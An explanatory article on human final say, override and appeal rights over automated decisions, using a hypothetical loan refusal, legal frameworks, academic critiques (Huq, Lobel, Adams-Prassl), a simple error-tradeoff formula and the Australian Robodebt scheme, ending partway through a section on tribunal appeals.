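# Human final say and appeals in automated decision-making

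## What it means for a person to have the final decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that follows the software's output with little or no human judgement. Lenders, employers, welfare offices and criminal courts use such software, and much law and debate now concerns what a human should be able to do about the result. A person has *final decision authority* when they can decide a case regardless of what the software recommends. In an *override*, a human replaces the software's output in a particular case. An *appeal* is a request by the affected person, after a decision, for review by someone with the power to change it.

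Many governments have adopted the idea, at least on paper. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to human review of important AI decisions, with a human having the final say. Many of these endorsements appear in AI ethics guidelines, and the right they describe can mean quite different arrangements. A housing loan, one of the paper's examples, can illustrate these differences.

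### One refusal, from data to appeal

In an invented case, Helen Marsh, a school cook, applies on a bank's website for a loan to buy a flat. The bank's software collects her payslips and her credit file, which still lists a debt she paid off two years ago. A statistical model calculates a score of 540 from this data. The bank requires at least 580, so the software recommends refusal. Within a minute, the bank's system turns the recommendation into a decision, and Helen gets an email about "lending criteria". She rings the bank and asks for somebody to look again. She wants to raise the old debt and explain that her income fell last year because she took unpaid leave to nurse her father, and that she is now back on full pay. The payslips are accurate, but the model has no field for the reason her income fell.

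A human could stand at any of these steps, with very different powers.

At the data stage, a clerk could compare the credit file with Helen's own papers and remove the debt. This is probably the easiest place to catch the error, and out-of-date records rarely affect only one applicant. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), the British data protection regulator, consulted from 31 March to 29 May on draft guidance about automated decision-making (ADM). One part of that draft, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), warns that errors such as out-of-date data can scale quickly and affect large numbers of people. But the clerk can't do anything about the unpaid leave, and a clerk who only types in the figures has no influence on the outcome.

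The analysts who built the model and the managers who chose 580 as the cut-off will never see Helen's file. They can change how heavily an old debt counts or lower the cut-off, but they do it for every applicant at once.

A loan officer who reads the file after the recommendation but before the refusal goes out can correct the recorded debt, ask for another payslip, or lend despite the score. This is the first stage at which the officer can use discretion, which is permission to weigh circumstances that the rule or the model leaves out. For example, an officer uses discretion when treating Helen's low year as past. The bank had no officer in this role in Helen's case.

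Whoever writes the notice cannot change the outcome, but the wording strongly affects whether Helen can. A notice that cites only "lending criteria" gives her nothing to correct. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the European standard in similar terms, as an account of how the person's data led to the result that is good enough for the person to check and contest it. Such an account may still fall short. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the explanations produced by explainable-AI methods do not by themselves meet the demands of a right to contest. Helen's case suggests why, since learning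 that a low income counted against her would tell her what the model did but give her no evidence that it was wrong to do it.

The appeal comes last. An employee with the whole file and the power to lend can do everything the loan officer could have done, and can also hear Helen's side. The process can be simple. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses credit on its website and lets the customer telephone to ask for human review. But under the British rules an organisation has a month to act on such a request, and two more if the request is complex, and the seller of the flat may not wait that long.

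Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one person took the trouble to look into the result.

### Contesting, opting out, and keeping machines out

*The right to human decision* divides the proposals into three forms. The first lets Helen contest the machine's refusal before a human reviewer. The second lets her opt out, for example by ticking a box on the application, so that a human underwriter handles her case from the start. The third excludes machines entirely from a kind of decision, so that no bank could let software decide on a home loan, even if Helen preferred it.

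The human rights scholar Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, sorts existing laws in much the same way, into bans, opt-outs and rights of appeal, and finds that they vary a good deal. The oldest, France's data law of 1978, banned courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. A second clause extended the ban to administrative decisions. The law seems to have had little practical effect; as far as Huq could tell, nobody ever applied it to machine learning. Shany reads the European Union's data protection directive of 1995 as an opt-out. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of 2022 also proposed one, though Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, describes the Blueprint as now abandoned.

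Human review after an automated decision is common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 19 policies on decisions that software makes alone and found that 12 explicitly gave people a right to human intervention. Policies in Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda prohibited no such decisions and relied on protections for the people subject to them.

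Statutes mix these forms. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, grants a right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that many scholars read this as a prohibition with exceptions, although the wording suggests an opt-out. Article 22 also grants a right to contest decisions made under some of the exceptions.

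The choice matters most because it determines how much the applicant has to do. Under a ban, Helen has to do nothing. To opt out, she has to know beforehand that software will decide, and guess that a human would treat her better. To contest a refusal, she has to understand it and find the time and nerve to dispute it. The ICO points out that people in precarious finances, people with certain disabilities and children may be less able to do that. But a ban also denies an automated decision to applicants who would have done better with one. Shany accepts that people may sometimes have good reason to insist on an AI system, where it does better work than a human.

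### Review before, review after, and supervision

The ICO's draft uses confusingly similar terms for human roles at two different stages. "Human involvement" is a person's part in reaching the decision, before it takes effect. "Human intervention" is a review that the affected person requests afterwards.

When review comes before the decision, a person considers every case while the outcome is still open. For example, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision for systems at its two highest impact levels. Such review reaches people who would never have complained, but a human must spend time on every file, including the great majority that nobody would dispute.

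Review on request takes up a reviewer's time only when someone objects, so it misses everyone who gives up, and it starts after the harm has begun. Whether review happens before or after the decision, the ICO requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, be trained in the system's limits, and consider the data behind the output. A reviewer who comes in after the decision must also consider any new evidence the person brings.

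Huq finds that the text of European law does not say whether the reviewer must reconsider the case on its merits or only check that the process ran properly. In Helen's case, a check of the process could turn up the stale debt but would miss the unpaid leave, because nothing malfunctioned there.

One compromise between reading every case and waiting for complaints is to have a human review only the cases where the system's confidence is low. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes systems that pass such cases to a human, who may be able to take other information into account. The designer wants the system to perform as well as possible on the cases it keeps, while handing over as few as possible because human effort is limited. This helps with borderline applicants but does much less for Helen, because a false record of an unpaid debt can be indistinguishable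 to a model from a true one, and the model may be quite confident in its refusal.

Supervising the system as a whole is different from either kind of review. A supervisor watches error rates, samples old files, moves the cut-off, or switches the software off. This may improve later decisions without changing Helen's refusal. The ICO therefore takes the view that spot checks satisfy neither requirement, because some decisions go out unread and the applicant has no way to start a check herself. Supervision and review do inform each other. For example, the ICO suggests that if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system itself may have a problem.

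### Signing and deciding

*Nominal review* is human sign-off without the time, information or power to decide otherwise. For example, a bank officer who has to clear two hundred refusals in an afternoon, with a screen that shows only the score and a button marked "confirm", signs off on the system's recommendations without deciding anything. The ICO calls this "a token gesture".

Evidence from one country, the UK, suggests that nominal review is fairly common. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many employers who automate their hiring are likely relying, without realising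 it, on solely automated decisions, the European legal category for decisions without meaningful human involvement. Thirty conversations cannot establish how common this is across the economy, but they show that an employer can be mistaken about whether its staff are actually making the decisions.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the officer has an hour for Helen's file, full authority to lend, and a letter confirming that she repaid the debt. The officer sees the score of 540, assumes the model must have detected something else, and refuses the loan. Nominal review is a fault in how the bank arranges the work, but automation bias can persist even when the work is arranged well, so giving officers more time and power does not guarantee that they will use either.

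Human decisions can be hard to distinguish from machine decisions. When an officer sees the score before reading the file, the score influences how they read it. The officer might have refused anyway, or might have refused only because of the score. The signature looks the same in both cases, and even the officer may not know which it was. *The right to human decision* lists this difficulty among the practical obstacles to any such right, and expects hybrids of human and AI decision-makers to make the distinction even harder to draw.

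Huq, who ultimately doubts that a right to a human decision has a sound general justification, argues that at present no decision is purely a machine's. Engineers choose the design, people generate and label the training data, and others keep the system running. If any human contribution were enough, every automated decision would already satisfy the right, and the right would change nothing. He concludes that a workable version must depend on timing, requiring human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person.

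The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) takes a similar approach. Designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions. If a personnel manager reviews records from an automatic clocking-in system and then chooses to warn an employee about lateness, a human has made the decision. Yet the ICO also considers it a human decision when a shop's terminal rejects a type of payment card that the business has chosen not to accept, because the machine only applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate anyone.

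### Two ways to get an override wrong

An officer with real authority can fail to correct a wrong output, for example by letting Helen's refusal stand because of a debt she no longer owes. The authority to correct wrong outputs also lets the officer replace right ones. Suppose the next applicant is a charming man whose finances really are hopeless. The officer likes him and approves the loan, and two years later the man loses the flat and the bank loses money.

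The *override rate*, the share of the software's outputs that humans replace, does not distinguish between the two. If officers reverse 4 refusals out of 100, the rate is 4 per cent, whether the four applicants were people like Helen or friends of the branch manager. A rate of zero could mean that the software is excellent or that officers confirm whatever they see. Reversals on appeal are no easier to interpret, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the bank turned down.

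To judge its officers, the bank would have to know which outputs were right. It can slowly learn this for the loans it makes by waiting to see who repays. It never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so when an officer leaves a wrong refusal in place, the bank has no record of the error unless the applicant disputes it.

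## Why people argue that a human should be able to overrule software

Arguments for letting humans overrule software often begin with people whom software has harmed. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights lists five such cases in its section on human alternatives. In one, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, so she could not get pain medication. She tracked down the explanation herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without relief.

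This patient reached doctors who had the power to override the software, but that was not enough to help her because they were afraid to use it. The White House does not explain what they feared. If they feared discipline or a lawsuit, the hospital could have promised to back them. If they suspected that the software had picked up something they had missed, they needed a way to check its records.

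In three of the other cases, people had nobody to turn to. Colorado's unemployment benefits system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready alternative. A fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people with slight discrepancies in their files, and they lost wages and tax returns without a chance to explain. A large corporation's software fired workers with no human review or appeal. The remaining case has a partial remedy. Software that checks signatures on postal ballots works less well for some voters, including those with disabilities, hyphenated names or new names, but at least 24 states require a procedure that lets voters fix the problem and have their vote counted.

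These cases show that software can do serious harm, but not that human reviewers would do less overall. The White House concedes that people make mistakes too and defends human review only as an important check. Huq gives the fullest critique of the idea. He tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision (accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way the state reasons, and the effects on society) and finds that none of them supports a general right.

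### Facts the software does not have

A program decides from the data it receives, which is sometimes wrong or missing a fact that ought to change the outcome. A human can ask a question, read a letter or notice that a prescription is for a dog, so a human should be able to look at the case and change the result. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas housing applicant whose background check was wrongly flagged, is a good example.

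The best reply is that having more facts does not guarantee a better decision. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people who use decision-support software mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow its advice less when it would help them most. He recommends that decision-makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to defer to the software. This may be good advice for hard judgements, but it applies much less to obvious errors in records. For example, a doctor can see that a dog's prescriptions don't belong in a woman's file without any special insight into her own abilities.

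If the data lacks a fact that matters, Huq would instead have the agency improve the data. Correcting cases one at a time may delay that improvement, because it keeps a poor system in use. This seems right for facts that come up often. But a circumstance that affects one applicant in fifty thousand will probably never get its own field in the data, and Taylor needed housing before anyone could redesign the system.

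### Rules that misfire

Even when software has every fact and applies a rule correctly, the rule may be wrong for the case, because whoever wrote it could not foresee everything. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant misses two because she is in a coma. The rule is meant to catch people who have stopped cooperating, and she hasn't. The software will stop her payments anyway, so somebody should have permission to make an exception.

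Huq answers with the legal distinction between rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, and standards, such as an instruction to "drive reasonably." Legislators who set a numerical limit have decided in advance not to consider the driver's circumstances, and a reviewer who makes exceptions undoes that deliberate choice. A person who accepts that the rule applies to her but hopes for leniency is asking for mercy, which nobody has a right to. Discretion also lets in prejudice, and Huq points to the disparities between American judges that grew after the Supreme Court loosened their sentencing guidelines.

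This reply is strong where lawmakers meant only the listed facts to count. But many laws depend on whether a claimant had "good cause" or acted reasonably. Huq thinks software could often apply these standards too, because thousands of routine decisions tend to turn a standard into predictable sub-rules. But he also holds that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, and deciding whether somebody had a good excuse arguably has one. He grants that human discretion can help the law adapt over time, although he thinks other institutions could do this.

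### Errors that software repeats

A fault in a program can affect every similar case, perhaps thousands of them, until somebody stops the program, while a careless clerk harms only the people whose files that clerk handles. The program will not stop itself, so a human must be able to intervene.

However, overruling a single decision leaves the fault in place, so the argument really supports a power to repair the system or switch it off. Huq prefers audits for this reason. Auditors can examine the program's code and watch how it behaves in use, without waiting for individuals to complain. Engineers can also fix a software fault once for everybody, whereas a prejudice common among four hundred officials has to be corrected in each of them.

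People can also misuse the power to stop a system. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which Huq reports had a far lower hit rate. Staff can stop using a tool even without formal power to do so. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites research by Pruss (2023) showing that the people who operate such systems can choose not to use them.

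Still, Huq allows that individual reversals may help to diagnose a faulty system. The White House wanted organisations to act on each reversal by applying the new decision in every part of the system, undoing the consequences of the old one, and trying to prevent the same error from recurring. A hospital that worked this way could correct the patient's record once, and she would no longer need each new doctor to be brave enough to overrule the software before she could get pain relief.

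### When overrides do more good than harm

Whether human review improves accuracy depends on how many errors reviewers fix and how many they make. Invented numbers can show how this works.

A reviewer can correct most of the software's wrong decisions and still increase the total number of errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 5 per cent of them, 500, are wrong. A reviewer reads every case and overturns 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 4 per cent of the 9,500 right ones. She corrects 300 errors but makes 380 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 580.

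To state the general condition, let

- e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong,
- s be the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns,
- f be the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns,
- L1 be the loss from leaving one wrong decision in place,
- L2 be the loss from overturning one right decision.

Out of N decisions, N·e are wrong. The reviewer mends s·N·e of them and so avoids a loss of s·N·e·L1. The other N·(1−e) decisions are right. The reviewer spoils f·N·(1−e) of these, at a cost of f·N·(1−e)·L2. Review does more good than harm when the loss it avoids is greater than the loss it causes. N appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

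s·e·L1 > f·(1−e)·L2

Dividing both sides by f·e·L1 gives a condition on the reviewer:

s/f > ((1−e)/e) · (L2/L1)

With an error rate of 5 per cent and equal losses, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one for her review to do more good than harm. The reviewer in the example is only 15 times as likely. The threshold would fall to 4 if the software were wrong in 20 per cent of cases and rise to 99 if it were wrong in 1 per cent, so the better the software gets, the harder it is for a reviewer of every case to improve on it. The benefit of review must also cover the reviewer's salary, which the formula leaves out.

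Human review can be worthwhile even when it adds more errors than it fixes, because some errors do more harm than others. The reviewer who corrects 300 errors and makes 380 still does more good than harm if leaving a wrong decision in place is at least 1.27 times as bad as overturning a right one. In some settings the difference in harm is much greater. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, contrasts mistakes that cause a wasted trip with mistakes that deprive a person of aid. Under its rule, the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This directs human effort to the decisions where an error does the most harm, although the paper does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

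Overturning a correct decision can also do harm. As Huq points out, a defendant whom a reviewer wrongly releases may commit a violent crime, and a benefit paid to someone who doesn't qualify may leave less for someone who does. So people who agree about how often reviewers err may still disagree about human review because they disagree about which errors matter.

The available evidence about s and f comes from a narrow range of decisions. Huq cites two studies in which probation officers' overrides made a risk assessment less accurate, and he concludes that human review seems generally to increase errors. In much of his evidence, the officer and the software are both predicting whether someone will reoffend. Checking a record against a document is much easier, and a reviewer who does only that might well beat a ratio of 19. We therefore can't learn much from his evidence about cases like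 Taylor's.

Sending the reviewer only the low-confidence cases also improves the balance between errors corrected and errors introduced. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and 300 of those are wrong. The same reviewer would correct 180 errors and introduce only 28. The reviewer would never see the other 200 wrong decisions, which the software did not mark as uncertain.

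### Who appeals

Appeals also select cases for review, but the people affected do the selecting. Suppose that all 500 wrong decisions in the example went against the person concerned, and that 400 of the 10,000 people appeal, half of them with good reason. The same reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the 200 wrong decisions, which is 120, and overturns 4 per cent of the 200 right ones, which is 8. This is a far better result than she got by reading everything. But she never sees the files of the other 300 people whom the software wrongly decided against, because they did not appeal.

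The appeals succeed in 128 cases out of 400, or 32 per cent, but the software is wrong in 5 per cent of all its decisions. The success rate covers only the decisions that people chose to dispute, so it depends on who appeals and how the reviewer treats their appeals, as well as on the software.

Suppose the agency makes appealing easier, and 2,000 people now appeal, 400 of them with good reason. The reviewer corrects 240 errors and introduces 64 new ones, so the success rate falls to about 15 per cent. Twice as many wronged people get help and the software is as accurate as before, but an official who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the software had improved. The software could also make twice as many errors without any change in the success rate, if the additional people it wronged did not appeal.

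Huq doubts that the people who appeal are mainly those with a good case. He thinks wealth, knowledge and social class are more likely to predict who appeals. He contrasts the "Catherine Taylors", whom the software wrongly refused, with the "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it rightly refused but who appeal anyway with a false story. The reviewer can't easily tell them apart, so some of the Elizabeth Taylors will win their appeals.

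This is a good reason to expect a higher f among appeals than in ordinary review, but it would take a lot to make appeals harmful. When half the appeals are justified, (1−e)/e among the appealed cases is 1. If both kinds of error do equal harm, appeals help on balance as long as the reviewer overturns wrong decisions at a higher rate than right ones. Even if the Elizabeths fooled her 30 per cent of the time, she would correct 120 errors and introduce 60. Huq's objection becomes serious when unjustified appeals heavily outnumber justified ones. His worry about class is harder to answer, because it concerns the 300 people who never appealed, whom a better reviewer would not help.

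Hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour, so an agency that learns of its software's mistakes only from appeals will hear about wrongful refusals but almost never about wrongful approvals.

### A hearing and reasons

Some people would want a human decision even if it corrected no errors. They argue that an authority that harms a person should treat her as someone who can speak for herself and understand what is happening to her, which requires listening to her and giving her reasons. They believe only another person can do these things, so the authority owes her a human decision.

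*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes giving reasons as a way of respecting human autonomy. It also says that having to write down reasons pushes an official to decide well, because she will think about her reputation, her colleagues' opinion and what will happen if somebody reviews the decision. A program can print an explanation without that pressure. Hearings may also have practical benefits for the authority. Huq discusses research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people are more likely to obey the law after an official has given them a hearing, though later work has challenged this.

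Huq's main reply is that a hearing before a human can be worse for a person's dignity than a decision by a machine. An official in an overloaded welfare office may rank a claimant in minutes, air her failings in front of a stranger, and perhaps take a dislike to her, none of which a machine does. Users of Woebot, a therapy program, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He adds that American law gives little support to the idea of participation for its own sake. For example, criminal defendants have a strong right to choose a lawyer, but the lawyer then does most of the participating.

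Huq observes that the state often gives no reasons for its decisions. For example, police stop people in the street and the Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explaining why. He also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied in advance.

Officials often fail to give reasons, but this doesn't show that people have no claim to them. A designer's reasons for building a model in a certain way are also not reasons for refusing a particular woman. Huq admits that he may not have a complete response to the view that a state's moral authority depends on letting people take part personally, though he doesn't find that view compelling.

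A related demand is that an authority judge people as individuals rather than by statistics about similar people. Huq replies that human officials generalise too, and that the law often accepts this, as when it requires everyone to wear a seatbelt. But he finds a narrow exception, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Huq's laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Huq, who is out, believes it is blue now because the odds favour it. His friend walks past and sees that it is blue, so her belief depends on the actual screen in a way that his doesn't. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, Huq was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with his friend's eyesight.

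This difference matters when an authority penalises someone for a past act. A penalty based on statistics about a group, and not on what the person did, doesn't deter because it gives people less reason to behave well. Huq considers this exception small, since most uses of machine learning by the state involve predictions. But the unemployment fraud system on the White House's list accused people of something they had supposedly already done. For such a system, the demand for evidence about the individual seems reasonable, although a machine could in principle use that evidence too.

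### Someone to answer for the decision

Some people argue that when a decision wrongly harms someone, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and face the consequences if they were at fault. They say software can't do this because it has no job to lose and no money to pay, so a human must have the final say.

Giving a human the final say may give the organisation someone to blame without helping the affected person. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* discusses what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which workers absorb responsibility for a system's failures much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The article also discusses whether workers have the training to interpret the system's results, what pressure they are under to accept them, and whether they have the right to reject them. If workers lack the training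 or the right, blaming them mostly protects the managers who bought the system.

The argument's premises also don't fully support its conclusion. They show that someone must answer for each decision, but that person need not have made it. A hospital can answer for its software's mistakes, and a director can answer for 10,000 decisions she never read.

Holding reviewers personally responsible can discourage them from overruling the software. If a doctor has to defend every override but never has to defend following the software, following it is safer for her, even when it is worse for the patient. Fear of blame may explain what happened to the woman with the dog, but there are other possible explanations.

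### What the critics want instead

The last argument Huq considers for human decisions is their effect on society as a whole. Human decisions cost more, so the state makes fewer of them, and for some uses of power, such as killing with drones, this could be a benefit. A right to a human decision might also guard against automation bias, or restrain organisations that hold large amounts of data and computing power. Huq shares some of these concerns, but he doubts that individuals exercising a right one at a time can shift the balance of power, and he points to the disappointing record of privacy rights that rely on each user's consent. He thinks regular audits and direct efforts to break up concentrated power are more promising.

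Huq would limit the use of software according to what it can do. Agencies should not use it where they have too little historical data, where there is nothing measurable to predict (critics say this of teachers' contributions to their pupils), or where the decision involves ethical judgement. For all other decisions, he suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must perform to common industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he acknowledges that it will take more work to establish what this requires.

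This would help people like Taylor only indirectly. Huq holds that an error in her case does not by itself show that anyone wronged her, and that the important question is whether the system was flawed. He compares this with criminal trials, where courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will still convict some innocent people. But those people can appeal. A system could meet every standard Huq proposes and still leave Taylor with no way to correct her record.

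Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, largely agrees with Huq. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he reads Huq as defending a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. On this view, software should be compared with the officials it would replace, including their delays and prejudices. Coglianese notes that claimants sometimes wait years for a human decision, and that eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers apparently works so well that people who use it are more likely to return to the site than people who never had a dispute. He expects that society may eventually demand a right to machine decisions in some cases.

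The eBay example shows that people can be content without a human, at least in a dispute over a purchase. It applies less to government, because a benefit claimant can't go elsewhere as an unhappy eBay customer can. Satisfaction with a process is also weak evidence that its results are correct.

The legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further, arguing that the law should include a right to demand automation, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people, and should sometimes prohibit human intervention. In an earlier draft, she calls a requirement for human final decision-makers in high-stakes processes "a flawed solution" where AI clearly has the advantage, and warns that it may perpetuate irrational fears. She criticizes lawmakers for comparing software with perfection instead of with people. She would compare the two on six points: performance, scale and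 access, how well anyone can explain the decisions, how easily people can trace failures, the prospects for improvement, and liability.

Lobel's main examples come from transport. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, and a nearly identical one in 2024. Lobel approves, arguing that a trucker's override could make the roads less safe. However, the part of the 2024 veto message that she quotes is about protecting workers and encouraging innovation, and contains no evidence on safety. She also describes aviation rules that let aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. This is a good example of a rule that favors automation in a risky situation, though the pilots are still in the cockpit.

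Her argument works best where everyone agrees on the goal and can measure it, as with preventing truck crashes. In these cases, e in the formula is small, and a human override is likely to replace a right action with a wrong one. The argument is less convincing when an agency refuses benefits, because people may disagree about the right decision and the claimant may know something the agency doesn't.

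Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, is just as critical of the right to a human decision but does not want less human involvement. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) considers the right's purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't protect people from bias or error. He wants the law to create real opportunities for people to act, to contest decisions and to hold someone accountable.

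He says a recent change in British law ended the general right to a human decision from January 2026. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the law now permits most decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement by default, provided they don't rely on special categories of sensitive data. People can no longer generally insist on a human from the start, but they keep the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

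## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, often using a calculation that could not show what they had earned. Between 2013 and 2015, the American state of Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and most of the accusations that it later re-examined were wrong. Both governments had cut back the human checks on such cases, and a careful official could have caught many of the errors. However, giving a human the final say would not have prevented all of the harm, because some of it came from rules that officials also had to apply.

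### How a yearly income became a debt

An Australian's income support payment for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS). The tax office had only earnings totals from employers, which could cover up to a full financial year.

A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme under Commissioner Catherine Holmes. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes the process:

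1. DHS compared the employers' totals with what each recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the recipient and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. In any fortnight where this average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.
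5. DHS demanded the money, sometimes with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

A hypothetical recipient, Joanne Reid, packs fruit for 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight. She earns nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports an income of zero. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so Joanne appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, or A$13,000 in total.

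Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$150. On an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, Joanne would lose half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,525, and the penalty would raise the bill to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. Averaging also makes her pay look A$1,000 too low in each fortnight she worked, but she drew no benefit then, so this doesn't reduce the debt.

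Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. But many recipients' earnings varied significantly between fortnights, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Income support exists partly to support people in fortnights when they earn little or nothing.

Joanne could get rid of the debt by proving what she had earned each fortnight, perhaps five years earlier. DHS's own website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

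Many people never responded. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent made contact, and some letters went to addresses that the recipients had left years before. Those who did respond could still end up with a false debt. If Joanne logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the software would average the figure without warning her. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could hardly know what to dispute.

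### The officers who used to check

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more detail about its payments. An officer who did this in Joanne's case would have learned that she worked for only half the year.

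The government removed this step to save money. It wanted DHS to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken the officers about 43 years at their old pace. It expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Royal Commission found that reducing human involvement was critical to the savings. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week, which matched the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

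Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. When the online system later failed, DHS hired many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but it kept averaging income until late 2019. Staff who had to treat a failure to respond as proof of a debt offered little more protection than the software. The earlier officers had protected people because they had time to investigate and the legal power to get facts from employers.

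Averaging was also unlawful, because the Social Security Act tied entitlement to a person's actual income in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would assess income in the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the two departments were preparing this proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister.

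A case officer might have seen that Joanne's debt was absurd, but could have cancelled it only if they had the power to override it and had not been instructed to use averaging. Even then, the officer could not have made averaging lawful or stopped DHS from using it on everyone else.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, examined the whole scheme and reported in April 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the law. DHS employees had contributed a good deal to the report, and DSS had given him a false account of why its lawyers' earlier warning no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled him. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was legal. Supervision of a whole system, which Adams-Prassl favours, can therefore also fail if the supervisor depends on the agency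 for information.

### Winning at the tribunal

People with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions independently. Appellants needed confidence and some idea of what DHS had done, which was almost impossible to work out from its documents. Some people did appeal, and in a number of these cases tribunal members set the debt aside because an average alone could not prove what a person had earned.

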